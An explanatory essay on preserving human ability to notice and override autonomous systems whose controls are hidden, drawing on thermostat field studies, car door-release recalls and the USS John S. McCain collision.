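# Keeping the ability to intervene in autonomous systems when their interfaces disappear

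## Interventions, overrides and the ways an interface disappears

Many machines and programs, including heating systems, cars and office software, now act on information from sensors and data feeds for hours or days without anyone directing them. Sometimes a person needs to stop or correct such a system, which requires a way to see what it is doing and give it a command. This becomes harder when the visible controls disappear.

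Home heating shows the problem on a small scale. An old wall thermostat has a dial with a mark at 20 degrees and perhaps a lamp that lights when the boiler fires. Someone who feels cold looks at the dial, turns it and hears a click. Suppose the house instead has a heating system that sets itself using motion sensors and a record of past weeks, with nothing on the wall. A guest who wakes at three in the morning in a cold room cannot tell whether the boiler has broken down, a schedule has lowered the temperature, or the software has classed the house as empty because the sensors registered no movement. If the only control is an app on the owner's phone, the guest can do little in any of these cases.

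The self-setting heating is an *autonomous system*, a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for a time without a person directing each one. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the old thermostat has a little because it switches the boiler by itself. A system's *interface* is everything through which a person perceives its state or gives it commands, including the dial, the lamp and the click. An *intervention* is any human action that stops, corrects or redirects a system while it is operating. An *override* is an intervention in which the human command takes precedence over what the system would otherwise do. If the owner asks for 21 degrees and the system holds 21 degrees, the owner has overridden the schedule. If the software only adds the request to its record of the household's habits and keeps the room at 17, the owner has tried to intervene but has not overridden the schedule.

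Writers on automation usually classify human roles by their place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* must approve each action, while a person *on the loop* supervises and can step in. In writing on weapons, *out of the loop* generally means that no human takes part, but the term can also describe a person who sits at the controls and no longer follows what the system is doing. The broader sense is more useful for discussing intervention, because a supervisor who has lost track can do little more than an absent one.

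In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should stop evaluating AI by these terms, because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop is taken to cover. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process includes steering and switching the cruise control on and off, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only the management of speed and distance, the same driver doing the same things is on the loop. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, so someone who approves every action without the means to judge any of them would still count as in the loop. Both criticisms seem right. The terms are still usable when applied to a particular action, as in "on the loop for following distance", but they don't specify how much control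 the person actually has.

### The two gulfs

A person's ability to intervene in an autonomous system depends in large part on the interface. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps that an interface has to bridge. The *gulf of evaluation* lies between the system's state and a person's judgement of whether it is the state they want. The *gulf of execution* lies between what the person wants and the commands the system accepts. Roughly, the first concerns knowing what state the system is in, and the second concerns knowing how to act on it.

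They illustrate the gulf of evaluation with a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the meter shows only the current level. The operator has to read it, wait, read it again and work out the difference. If it reads 40 centimetres now and 46 a minute later, the level is rising six centimetres a minute. The meter provides all the information needed, but a busy operator may not get round to the calculation. A display that shows the rate directly narrows the gulf without any change to the tank or the valve.

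Hutchins and colleagues warn that skilled users of a poor interface often feel that it is perfectly direct. They quote an expert in the text editor vi, who thinks "delete that word" and finds that the fingers have already typed the command. They argue that practice makes the gulf easier to cross but no smaller. This matters for overrides because most people rarely perform them, so they have to cross the gulf without the help of habit, and often in a hurry.

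In 1985, programs mostly waited for instructions, so a person formed a goal, gave a command and checked the result. With an autonomous system, the order is often reversed. The system acts first, and the person has to work out what happened and whether it is a problem before looking for a control. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) can account for this sequence. It pairs the gulfs of execution and evaluation with seven stages of action (a goal, three stages of doing and three of evaluating), and the cycle can start with either a goal or an event in the world.

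The gulfs also help sort failures. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) applies them to three well-known cases. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, fragmented alarms and a slow printer kept operators from learning the reactor's state, which is a failure of evaluation. On the USS John S. McCain, a US Navy destroyer that was in a collision, the steering and throttle controls were inside touchscreen menus, which the paper classes as a failure of execution. The touch-sensitive steering-wheel controls of Volkswagen's ID.4 electric car gave drivers nothing to feel and widened both gulfs. This sorting is rough, because the paper also says the destroyer's menus obscured key parameters from the crew, which is a failure of evaluation.

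### Four ways an interface disappears

An interface can fade from attention because it is well designed, move into sensors in the surroundings, move from physical controls into software menus, or be removed because its makers expect the system to act alone. People call all four interfaces "invisible", but a person who wants to intervene has very different options in each case.

The case for technology that fades from attention dates from 1991, when Mark Weiser of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center described "ubiquitous computing" in *The Computer for the 21st Century*. Weiser held that the most profound technologies are the ones that disappear. He attributed this to human psychology, since people stop being aware of things they have learned well enough. A passer-by reads a street sign without noticing that they are reading, which leaves their attention free for other goals. Electric motors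 disappeared in a similar way. A workshop at the turn of the twentieth century had a single engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Later, small motors were built into the machines themselves, and the shop manual of a typical car in Weiser's day showed 22 motors and 25 solenoids. A careful driver might be able to tell whenever one of them started, but would have no reason to.

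Interfaces that disappear do save attention. Weiser planned for hundreds of computers in a room, and three hundred devices that each took ten seconds of someone's attention an hour would use up fifty minutes of it. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, Weiser and Brown (1996) also wanted people surrounded by computers to remain "serene and in control". They described calm technology as moving between the periphery and the centre of attention. A driver, for example, does not listen to the engine but notices an unusual noise at once, and can act on it once it is at the centre of attention. Weiser and Brown insisted that the person must be in charge of this movement. They also conceded that some technology need not be calm at all.

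Weiser and Brown (1995) opened an earlier version of the essay with their favourite example, the Dangling String, which added an interface where there had been none. The artist Natalie Jeremijenko hung eight feet of plastic string from a small motor in a ceiling. The motor took its signal from a network cable and twitched with each passing bit of data. When the network was busy, the string whirled with a characteristic noise, and people in nearby offices could see and hear it without watching a screen.

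An interface that fades in this way is still there when someone looks for it, as the street sign is. But Weiser also expected most of the new computers to be "invisible in fact as well as in metaphor", and the comparison with motors is weaker for these. A driver works a wiper motor with a switch and sees the result on the glass, whereas a computer that determines when to heat a room or lock a door makes choices itself, and somebody may want to reverse them. Weiser saw part of this problem. He warned at some length about privacy and, in a passage about installing new software, remarked that "it may be impossible to find all the computers in a room."

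Weiser's laboratory was already moving interfaces into the surroundings. Staff wore active badges, clip-on computers that broadcast the wearer's identity to receivers around the building. Doors opened for the right badge, telephone calls followed people from room to room, and appointment diaries filled themselves in from records of who had been where. Designers call this *implicit interaction*, meaning that the system treats ordinary behaviour, such as walking into a room, as input. An *ambient system* is one built into a room, building, vehicle or worn device that senses and acts without anyone addressing it directly. People have to give far fewer small commands, but they can give one by accident, and they may find nothing to press when they want to give one deliberately. For example, when the lights go out because office workers have been sitting still, the workers wave their arms to override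 the system, guessing at what it will detect.

A system can use sensors without shutting people out, however. In Weiser's sketch of a morning in the future, an alarm clock detects that its owner, Sal, is stirring and asks "Coffee?" The clock recognises only "yes" and "no", but unlike the diaries it asks a question, and that is enough to put Sal in the loop.

When controls move into software menus, the commands still exist, but operators can no longer reach for them in a fixed place. Goedicke and colleagues attribute the shift to cost and to manufacturers' wish for flexibility. They would like physical controls to return, including ones that move by themselves to match the system's state, though their proposal is still a concept with early prototypes. Screens can hold more functions than any panel of switches, and they don't have to hide them. Hutchins and colleagues list three properties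 that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman expected of a direct interface: the object of interest stays in view, people act on it physically or through labelled buttons, and each operation is quick and reversible, with a visible effect. A good screen can meet all three, but not if the stop command is three menus down on a display that is showing something else.

Designers sometimes leave out a control because they do not expect anyone to need it. Goedicke and colleagues see this attitude behind the Three Mile Island accident, where the plant's design rested on the assumption that engineers could fully anticipate failures. Military officials more often cite speed as the reason for reducing the human role. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air defence command, who told US senators in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human in the loop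 to a human on the loop so that decisions could come "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, doubted that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision. Without the approval step, a supervisor remains but has to notice a bad action unprompted. If the makers also remove the controls needed to intervene, the supervisor cannot recover them, however skilled or persistent.

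### The steps of an intervention

An intervention requires the same steps however the interface disappeared, and the guest in the cold bedroom could fail at any of them.

| Step | What the guest needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sign that the heating has changed something | The room cools slowly while the guest sleeps |
| Understand | The reason for the change | A broken boiler and an "empty house" setting feel the same |
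| Find the control | A dial, a switch or the app | The app is on the owner's phone |
| Act | The ability to use the control | The app asks for a password |
| Have the command take effect | Software that ranks the request above its schedule | The schedule restores 17 degrees |
| Confirm | Evidence that the boiler has responded | The radiators take half an hour to warm up |

Noticing, understanding and confirming belong to the gulf of evaluation, and finding the control and using it belong to the gulf of execution. Whether the command takes effect depends mostly on what happens inside the machine. The 1985 account could largely assume that it would, because a program that did nothing on its own had no competing plan. An autonomous system may have a schedule, a safety rule or another user's instruction that outranks the new command.

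A little arithmetic shows why one bad step is enough to defeat the whole. Let p₁ be the chance that a person notices, p₂ the chance that someone who has noticed also understands, and so on through the six steps. The chance of a complete intervention is then the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each step has a 95% chance of success, P is about 74%. At 90%, it is about 53%. P can also never exceed its smallest factor. If a supervisor has a 20% chance of noticing that something is wrong, P is at most 20%, however good the stop button is. These figures are only illustrative, but the structure suggests that designers should start with the weakest step, which may well not be the one they find easiest to improve. The steps also share a limited amount of time, so seconds spent working out what is happening are no longer available for acting.

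The model is too strict in places. An *emergency stop*, a dedicated control that brings a machine to a safe halt and takes precedence over its other functions, requires very little understanding, because a worker can press it on the suspicion that something is wrong. Confirmation is also a special case, because a command may work even if nobody can tell that it has. But someone who sees no response may press the same button again, and on many devices a second press cancels the first.

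People can also retry a failed step while time remains, for example by trying another menu or telephoning the owner. Retrying does not help with the first step, noticing that the system is acting, because someone who has not noticed has no reason to try anything.

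## Noticing that a system is acting

In an ambient system, sensors collect readings, software infers what is happening from them, and the system acts on the result. People nearby usually notice only the action, and sometimes they miss even that.

The Nest, a learning thermostat released in the United States in 2011, is a simple example. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) describes its Auto-Away function. If the motion sensor in the wall unit detects no movement within its range for about two hours, the software treats the home as empty and switches to a temperature the owner has chosen for an empty home. Someone working in a back room cannot see where the sensor's range ends, and the only sign in that room that the thermostat has switched is a slow drift in temperature.

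Sometimes even the program that takes an action has no record of the reasons for it. In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards (2001) criticised a software framework that let programmers assemble applications from ready-made parts. Some parts gathered sensor readings and others turned them into conclusions, such as who was in a room. The application received the conclusions without the reasoning, so it could not show users why it had acted unless its designer altered the other parts.

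The same paper describes PEPYS, a system at Xerox's EuroPARC laboratory that recorded what people were doing and drew conclusions about it, often wrongly, without giving them any feedback. One of the two researchers took part in its evaluation and was surprised to learn that PEPYS had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it. A house guest is unlikely to notice such tracking, since even a specialist in these systems missed it.

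Autonomous systems differ from desktop software in four ways that make their actions harder to notice. The same input can have different results in different circumstances. If a hall light responds to movement at night but not at noon, people have trouble learning what its normal behaviour is. Input is also often implicit, and in the extreme case every gesture becomes a command, which designers call the Midas touch problem. These systems also act without being asked, when nobody is watching for a result. Finally, the rules or learned models behind an action may be so complex that a person who notices it cannot tell whether it is a mistake.

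### Five questions for a house full of sensors

*Making Sense of Sensing Systems* (Bellotti, Back and colleagues, 2002) draws on research into how people manage conversations, for example how listeners show that they are following, to derive five questions that the user of any system must be able to answer. A screen, keyboard and mouse make them so easy to answer that designers seldom think about them, but designers of systems that take their input from sensors have to find new ways to help users answer them.

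*Address* is the problem of directing a command at one device without addressing the others. A keyboard belongs to one computer, but in a kitchen with a voice-controlled speaker, oven and television, "turn it off" could refer to any of the three or be a remark to another person. Bellotti and colleagues thought accidental address could be dangerous, for example if a voice-activated car phone responds to ordinary talk and competes for the driver's attention.

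*Attention* concerns whether the system is receiving input. A flashing cursor shows where typing will go, but a hallway camera may record a visitor without any visible sign. Conference Assistant, a research system of the period, logged the location and the arrival and departure times of anyone in range and passed them to other people at the conference, with no reminder that it was doing so. EuroPARC did better by placing monitors next to its cameras in public areas, so people who saw themselves on a screen knew they were on camera.

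A person who has the system's attention must still specify an *action*, including its target and extent. "Make it warmer" doesn't specify which rooms, by how much or until when. *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances* (Kianzad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports an exploratory survey in which owners of smart appliances raised concerns about open-ended spoken requests, which force the system to make assumptions. The person who spoke may not realise that the system has made any.

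*Alignment* is the match between what the person wanted and what the system is doing or has done. Suppose someone asks the house to lock up for the night and the bolt on the back door jams. If the house gives no report, the failure looks the same as success. Sound can help because people can notice it without looking at anything. In a system called Digital Voices, devices exchanged data through audible tones, slowly enough for people nearby to hear the exchange as it happened.

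The last question, *accident*, covers avoiding mistakes and recovering from them. If a house has just dimmed the lights, lowered the blinds and started the dishwasher, "undo that" does not specify which of the three to reverse. Bellotti and colleagues point out that people can correct a mistake only if it becomes visible in time. They also found that the designers of two sensing prototypes had not mentioned the possibility of error.

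These questions, like the 1985 account of the two gulfs, mostly assume that the person starts the exchange. If the house acts first, the person has to begin with the question of alignment, which nobody will do without some sign that the house has acted.

### Why a system has to show its reasons

Bellotti and Edwards argued that any system acting on its inferences must show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it, a property they called *intelligibility*. They reasoned that the right action often depends on facts about people that no sensor can detect and no software can reliably infer. A system can register that two colleagues are in the same room, but not whether one trusts the other with her notes. People also improvise, so designers cannot write rules for every case in advance, and people are bad at keeping a system informed about their plans. The decision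 therefore has to stay with the person, who can make it only if they understand what the system is doing or about to do.

The main example is a thermostat. An ordinary one displays the temperature it is set to maintain, so if the room is very hot and the setting looks reasonable, the occupant can work out that the air conditioning has failed. If the thermostat has no display, or the occupant does not know where it is or that it exists, the equipment may still work perfectly, but the occupant can no longer tell a broken machine from a working one with the wrong setting.

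The argument contains two claims, one about the limits of inference and one about what people need to see. The second does not obviously depend on the first, since the hidden thermostat causes trouble even when it makes no mistakes.

### Nineteen homes with a learning thermostat

Yang and Newman's study of the Nest thermostat gives some evidence on both claims. The Nest cost $249, while an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Besides Auto-Away, it had Auto-Schedule, which built a schedule in about a week from the temperature changes people made and kept adjusting it. Between February and September 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 US households. In ten of the households, the main user also kept a three-week diary of comings and goings, changes to the thermostat and reactions to it.

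Most participants liked the product, mainly for its design and phone control, but they disagreed about how well it learned. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these participants kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said the learning did not work well.

One man was content with his thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter had visited and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down, and the thermostat learned the change as a routine. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant called the thermostat "arrogant" because it didn't keep to a temperature set for that evening.

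In one of the diaries, a man working at home began to feel hot and found at ten past two that the house was at about 80°F (27°C). Auto-Away had classed the house as empty. He set the temperature back to 73°F (23°C) and switched Auto-Away off. He wasn't sure this had solved the problem, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while the house was empty. He regretted switching Auto-Away off, but still didn't trust it enough to turn it back on.

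The opposite error, Auto-Away failing to start when people went out, was harder to catch. It wasted energy in four of the ten diary households, and in one of them it went unnoticed for several days during the hottest week. This makes sense because people at home notice a wrong action by feeling its effects, and nobody is home to feel them when Auto-Away fails to start.

Participants who noticed a problem often could not explain it. One suspected he had pressed the button for "still at home" too often and had taught the thermostat to stop using Auto-Away. Months later he decided the thermostat was in a poor place to detect movement. Another deleted some temporary settings from the schedule, found that the thermostat had stopped learning, and assumed it was his fault. A third complained that the instructions called for trust "perhaps before trust is earned".

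Most of the energy savings that Yang and Newman saw came from people who watched the device. One man read in its energy history that the air conditioner ran for ten hours or more a day. He raised the setting by one degree and saw the running time fall to six or seven hours. But most participants paid less attention to the history once they had settled on a schedule.

The study covers one early version of one product, and its sample probably understates the difficulty. Of the 19 main users, 18 were men, and participants tended to be well off and technically skilled. Others in these households often used the Nest like an ordinary thermostat. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) suggests that this division persists. In it, domestic workers in the UK describe AI devices in their own homes and their employers'. In many households men managed the settings, while women were "passenger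 users" whose data the devices collected. Participants also reported that devices sometimes activated unexpectedly even after someone had turned off the listening features.

### What better inference changes

Software can now infer far more about people than it could in 2001 or 2012. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) tested IoTGPT, a home controller built on a large language model, with 15 people. One of its two user studies examined whether the controller could carry a person's preferences over to a home with different equipment, such as a fan instead of an air conditioner. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) evaluates whether models can turn stored memories of a user into the right device commands.

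Part of Bellotti and Edwards's 2001 argument now looks dated. They thought that no air conditioner could detect that its owner had just come back from a run and would find her usual setting too warm. A watch can now show that she has been running, and a record of past evenings can indicate that she prefers a cooler setting afterward. They also predicted that systems relying on clever interpretation by machines were "destined to fail", which was too strong.

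Several of the Nest's failures also came from weak sensing. A single motion sensor on one wall could not detect a man at his desk, but more sensors could have. A system with access to the family calendar might have inferred that the daughter's visit was temporary. Yang and Newman accept that the Nest did not account for many things it could easily have measured, including humidity and the presence of guests. But they maintain that more data would not eliminate such failures, because some preferences change and some events are too rare to form a pattern.

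Better inference would not help in some of the other cases. When two people in a house disagree about the heating, knowing exactly what each prefers does not settle whose preference should win. Someone who has not yet decided whether to invite colleagues to dinner has no intention for the software to detect. The participant with the "arrogant" thermostat had stated exactly what temperature to hold, so the failure did not come from poor inference. The man who deleted his settings needed an explanation, which a more accurate thermostat would not necessarily have given him.

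Higher accuracy may make the remaining mistakes harder to notice. If a home takes 200 actions a day and 95% of them are right, it makes ten mistakes a day, and the occupants learn to check it. If 99.9% are right, it makes about one mistake every five days, and the occupants have probably stopped checking. They are much better off overall, but they depend more on the system to show them its mistakes. The case for intelligibility therefore still holds, and it seems better supported than the claim about sensing from which Bellotti and Edwards derived it.

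### What people want a system to tell them

A full account of how a modern system reached a decision would be useless to most people. In *Breaching the future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) explored what kind of explanation would be enough. They ran two workshops of about 75 minutes with 20 University of Nottingham staff and 12 visitors to a technology festival. The method came from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who disturbed familiar situations so that people would reveal expectations they normally left unspoken. Participants saw slides about a man called Donald, whose home regulated its temperature, bought his groceries, managed his electricity and monitored his lifestyle. Everything went well in the first version, but in the second, windows opened for no apparent reason and the house sent his old car away for recycling.

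Many participants at first dismissed the problems as technical faults that somebody would fix, but they objected when they imagined them in their own homes. They did not ask to see the systems' inner workings. One said that everybody already lives with a gas boiler they do not understand, and another replied that they do understand the thermostat. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people want a simple account of what the system is doing, why, and on whose behalf.

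The last item adds to the 2001 list. If a house orders a spare part for the washing machine, the owner may know that the machine broke and still wonder whether the choice of part serves the household or the manufacturer. The system could disclose all its sensor readings without answering that question.

Participants also wanted to be told about an action before or during it rather than afterwards. Designers had already worked on both. Feedforward is information about what an action will do, given beforehand, and slow-motion feedback stretches an action out so that people have time to react. But the same participants disliked interruptions. One imagined coming home with fifteen shopping bags and hearing the house ask about carrots. Others thought spoken health advice in front of guests would be embarrassing.

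Participants were reacting to invented, deliberately extreme stories, and one protested that nobody would program a house so stupidly. The workshops are therefore better evidence of what people expect than of what they would notice or tolerate after a year in such a home. They still show that people want to know what the house is doing but do not want it to notify them constantly.

### The dispute over calm technology

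With calm technology, Weiser and Brown tried to avoid that conflict by keeping information at the edge of attention until someone needed it. In 2006 the computer scientist Yvonne Rogers criticised the whole programme, arguing, in Yang and Newman's summary, that a strong commitment to invisible computing conflicts with the ambition to build smart systems that learn about their users. She proposed that the field stop emphasising smart systems and design engaging experiences instead. The Nest study lends her proposal some support, because participants gained most when they were paying attention to the device.

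The usual reply is that signals lose their effect when there are too many. *DataCrumb* (2026) reports on a physical device that signals when websites are tracking a person in the background. Three students who each lived with the device for three days described its alerts as "constant" or "repetitive", and the paper discusses desensitisation and privacy fatigue among its findings. The study is too small and short to show how common these reactions are, but they fit the complaints from Nottingham. Bellotti and colleagues had already advised designers to use alert boxes sparingly because they irritate people.

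Yang and Newman take a position between the two. They think a thermostat needs both intelligence and some involvement from its owner, because only the owner knows, for example, that five guests are coming to dinner. But they expect people to live with dozens or even hundreds of such services, and so to have only a little attention for each. They call this *constrained engagement*. They suggest adding small pieces of explanation to things people already do, such as changing the temperature, because few owners will study a thermostat.

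This seems roughly right, and simple arithmetic shows why. The chance that someone notices an unwanted action through a signal is the chance that the system signals it, s, multiplied by the chance that the person attends to the signal, a:

p₁ = s × a

Suppose one of the home's 200 daily actions is unwanted. If the home announces all 200, s is 1, but the occupants may attend to only one announcement in ten, which makes p₁ 10%. If it announces only the ten actions its software is least certain about, it may miss the unwanted one 30% of the time. But if the occupants attend to eight in ten of these rarer announcements, p₁ rises to 56%. These numbers are invented, and show only that adding signals can reduce the chance of noticing. With no signals at all, that chance is always zero.

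Bellotti and Edwards likewise proposed that a system should consult people more when it is less certain what they want. Any such scheme misses confident mistakes, because they produce no signal. People who suspect such a mistake need a record they can consult whenever they choose. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a version of this record for SpotMe, an AI assistant that offers help unprompted. Participants first experienced its help and then explored an "Audit" panel that showed both when it had stepped in and when it had held back, which few interfaces show. A similar record might have helped the household whose air conditioning ran through the hottest week, since they needed to notice something the thermostat had not done.

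## Controls that are hidden, moved to screens or removed

Someone who notices that a system is doing the wrong thing still has to find a control and use it. Much of the evidence on these steps comes from car and ship accidents, because investigators record what people tried to do beforehand and why it failed.

### Door releases that people cannot find

Many electric cars have electronic door latches that occupants open by pressing a button. If a crash has cut the power, the button does nothing, and the occupant needs a mechanical release, usually a small lever. In a Tesla's front doors, the lever is beside the window switches. Kovac (2026) points out in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* that passengers may not be familiar with it.

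Car door latches show how people can fail to intervene only because they can't find the control, though a latch is not an autonomous system. Trapped occupants know there is a problem and want to get out, and the lever would work if they pulled it. But they have to find it, perhaps in the dark or in a burning car, and they press the electronic button every day and may never have touched the lever.

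In August 2026 China's market regulator ordered a recall of more than 4 million cars from 11 manufacturers because their emergency releases were too hard to find. Nearly 2.98 million of them were Teslas (Popa, 2026, *China is recalling millions of EVs*). Most of the others came from Chinese makers, including Xiaomi (390,435 cars), Leapmotor (371,200) and Xpeng (264,842). The levers worked, but their colour was too close to that of the surrounding trim. If a severe collision disabled the low-voltage electrical system, occupants might not get out quickly and rescuers might be unable to reach them (Global Times, 2026, *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules*).

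Most of the manufacturers are adding warning labels, which help only if a person looks in the right place and has enough light to read them. Several are also updating their software to change how the doors unlock and to lower the windows automatically after an impact. Automatic lowering means the occupant doesn't have to search, but it works only if the electrical system survives long enough. Popa regards the recall as a temporary measure until the hardware changes.

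A Chinese standard that applies from 2027 largely bans concealed and retractable door handles and requires mechanical unlocking that works without electricity.

In October 2026 four Chinese government bodies published separate, broader draft rules on innovative car designs. From January 2027, manufacturers seeking approval for a new model would have to submit more test data on such designs. The draft would also ban fully hidden door handles. Potter reports in *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles* that recessed handles could stay if they worked mechanically and left at least 2.4 by 0.8 inches (about 6 by 2 centimetres) of space for a hand. The draft would also require physical controls for lights, wipers and defogging.

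American regulators have been more hesitant. In November 2025 Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the 2022 Model 3. His car had caught fire after a head-on collision, and the electronic door controls had failed. He could not find the manual release, so he climbed into the back and left through a rear window. Fortune (2025) reported that in December the agency began evaluating his claim that the release was "hidden, unlabeled, and not intuitive to locate during an emergency". The review covered an estimated 179,701 cars, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that it closed on 22 July 2026.

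The agency refused to open a defect investigation. Reuters reported that the agency had only one consumer complaint of this kind about the 2022 Model 3, and it concerned Clouse's own car. Clouse had argued that the release broke a federal standard for doors. But Kovac notes that federal rules cover locks, latches and hinges, and do not specify where an emergency release must be or how clearly a manufacturer must label it. It is hard to classify a working lever as defective under rules like these, although the Chinese regulator did.

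At the same time, NHTSA granted a California resident's petition for a new rule requiring all cars to have manual releases that are "intuitively obvious" and still work after a complete electrical failure. Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules After Deaths* (2026) presented this as the start of work on new requirements, but an agency spokesperson told Kovac that NHTSA had begun gathering information and had not decided to issue a standard.

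The petition proposed that the rule apply to cars sold from 2030. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety thought that date was unlikely, since other vehicle-safety rules have taken up to 15 years. A House of Representatives committee had advanced a bill in May that would force the agency to act, but by late July neither chamber had passed it.

In December 2025 a Bloomberg investigation identified at least 15 people who had died in crashes in which Tesla doors could not open. This is compatible with NHTSA's single complaint, because Bloomberg looked at Teslas in general while the petition concerned one model year, and people who die in a crash cannot file complaints. A more visible lever might not have saved all 15, since some may have had fatal injuries, and an inside lever is useless to an unconscious occupant or to a rescuer who cannot reach it. But a contrasting colour costs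 so little that the case for obvious releases doesn't depend on knowing exactly how many deaths they would have prevented.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

When designers move controls to a screen, the effect of a command may depend on a setting elsewhere in the system, which makes mode confusion more likely. *Mode confusion* is acting on a wrong belief about which mode a system is in or who controls it. A harmless example is typing a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on. The password is wrong even though the keyboard works and the person pressed the right keys.

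Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

About a year earlier, the Navy had replaced the destroyer's traditional steering controls with a touchscreen system, though the main steering station, the helm, also had a physical wheel. *Safety Investigation into Collision* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, says the crew could steer from five stations. One sailor at the helm usually controlled both steering and speed, but a second could take over speed control at the lee helm, the station next to it.

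In computer-assisted mode, two sailors had to act before steering moved from one station to another. In backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without permission. This allowed sailors elsewhere to take control immediately if an attack destroyed the bridge, as Miller, Rose and colleagues explain in an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica.

At 4:36 that morning the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, ordered the crew to use backup manual mode. Miller and colleagues say he did so because months of false alarms, including dozens that August, had destroyed his trust in the automated functions. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) gives a different account, based on findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Sanchez told its investigators that the mode gave a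 more direct connection to the steering and that the crew was more comfortable with it. He did not cite the alarms. On either account he wanted firmer control of the ship, but backup manual mode removed a safeguard against losing control.

At about 5:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time, so he ordered the lee helm to take over the speed. Most of the times below come from the log in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

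| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm by mistake, and the rudders return to the centre |
| 5:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the left propeller shaft |
| 5:21:00 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering, with the tanker about 530 metres away |
| 5:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the right shaft, but the two throttles are not linked |
| 5:22:07 | After an order to slow down, only the left shaft slows |
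| 5:23:01 | A station at the stern takes the steering |
| 5:23:16 | The helm takes it back |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the throttles |
| 5:23:27 | The stern station takes the steering again |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker strikes the destroyer |

Nobody has established exactly how steering control moved between stations. Three sailors at the consoles denied touching any control that could have transferred it. But the system's digital logs contained no sign of a malfunction, and the NTSB concluded that a sailor had transferred it unintentionally, probably from the lee helm. Each screen displayed the name of the station in control in a small box, in green text slightly larger than 12-point type, but neither the helmsman nor the lee helmsman noticed it.

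When the helmsman turned the wheel and the ship did not respond, he reported a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do. Nothing was wrong with the steering, and the sailor beside him could have used it. The ship had needed a few degrees of right rudder to hold its course against the current, so it began to drift left with the rudders centred. The officers looked for a mechanical fault, had the helmsman switch to the reserve steering units, and sent sailors to the stern to steer from there.

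The speed controls then made the turn worse. While the helm controlled both shafts, the throttles were linked, so moving one moved the other. The transfer unlinked them. The lee helmsman remembered ticking a small on-screen box to link them again, but investigators found that they had stayed separate. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman reduced the left shaft to 44 revolutions a minute while the right shaft stayed at 87. The ship had been turning left at about a quarter of a degree per second, and by 5:23:24 that rate had doubled and the ship was pointing 46 degrees left of its 5:21 heading. Sanchez recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero and not understanding why the ship was turning.

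The sailors had an override within reach, a large red button at the helm that would return steering to that station no matter which station had it. The NTSB found that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing this button when the steering seemed to fail, according to the findings reproduced in PassageMaker. But many of the sailors believed that the button sent control to the stern.

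According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor at the stern pressed the button there at 5:23:01 and gained control of the steering. A sailor on the bridge, intending to help, then pressed the bridge's button and took control away from the stern. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* reports that the bridge button was never pressed. The Navy's log supports Miller and colleagues' account of a later press on the bridge, since it records the helm regaining the steering at 5:23:16.

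The stern station also briefly turned the ship the wrong way, towards the tanker. In the Navy's account, its console was set to 33 degrees of left rudder, and the sailor there took control without checking. The Singaporean investigators describe the same rudder movement as a steering test.

The collision came 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the transfer of steering. Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the destroyer could have cleared the tanker's bow until about 30 seconds before the collision, so the crew had about 2 minutes and 50 seconds to act. The helmsman needed only about 20 seconds to notice that he could not steer. Getting control at the stern took another two minutes, whereas pressing the red button would have taken a moment. Steering passed to the stern station for the last time at 5:23:27, just as the chance to avoid the tanker was running out.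 Even then, the crew applied 15 degrees of right rudder when the situation called for 35 degrees and full reverse, so they probably did not realise how close the tanker was.

### How much the screens were to blame

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributes the collision to the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which resulted in poor training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The NTSB did not name the touchscreens as the probable cause, but its full report found that the design of the touchscreen system "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

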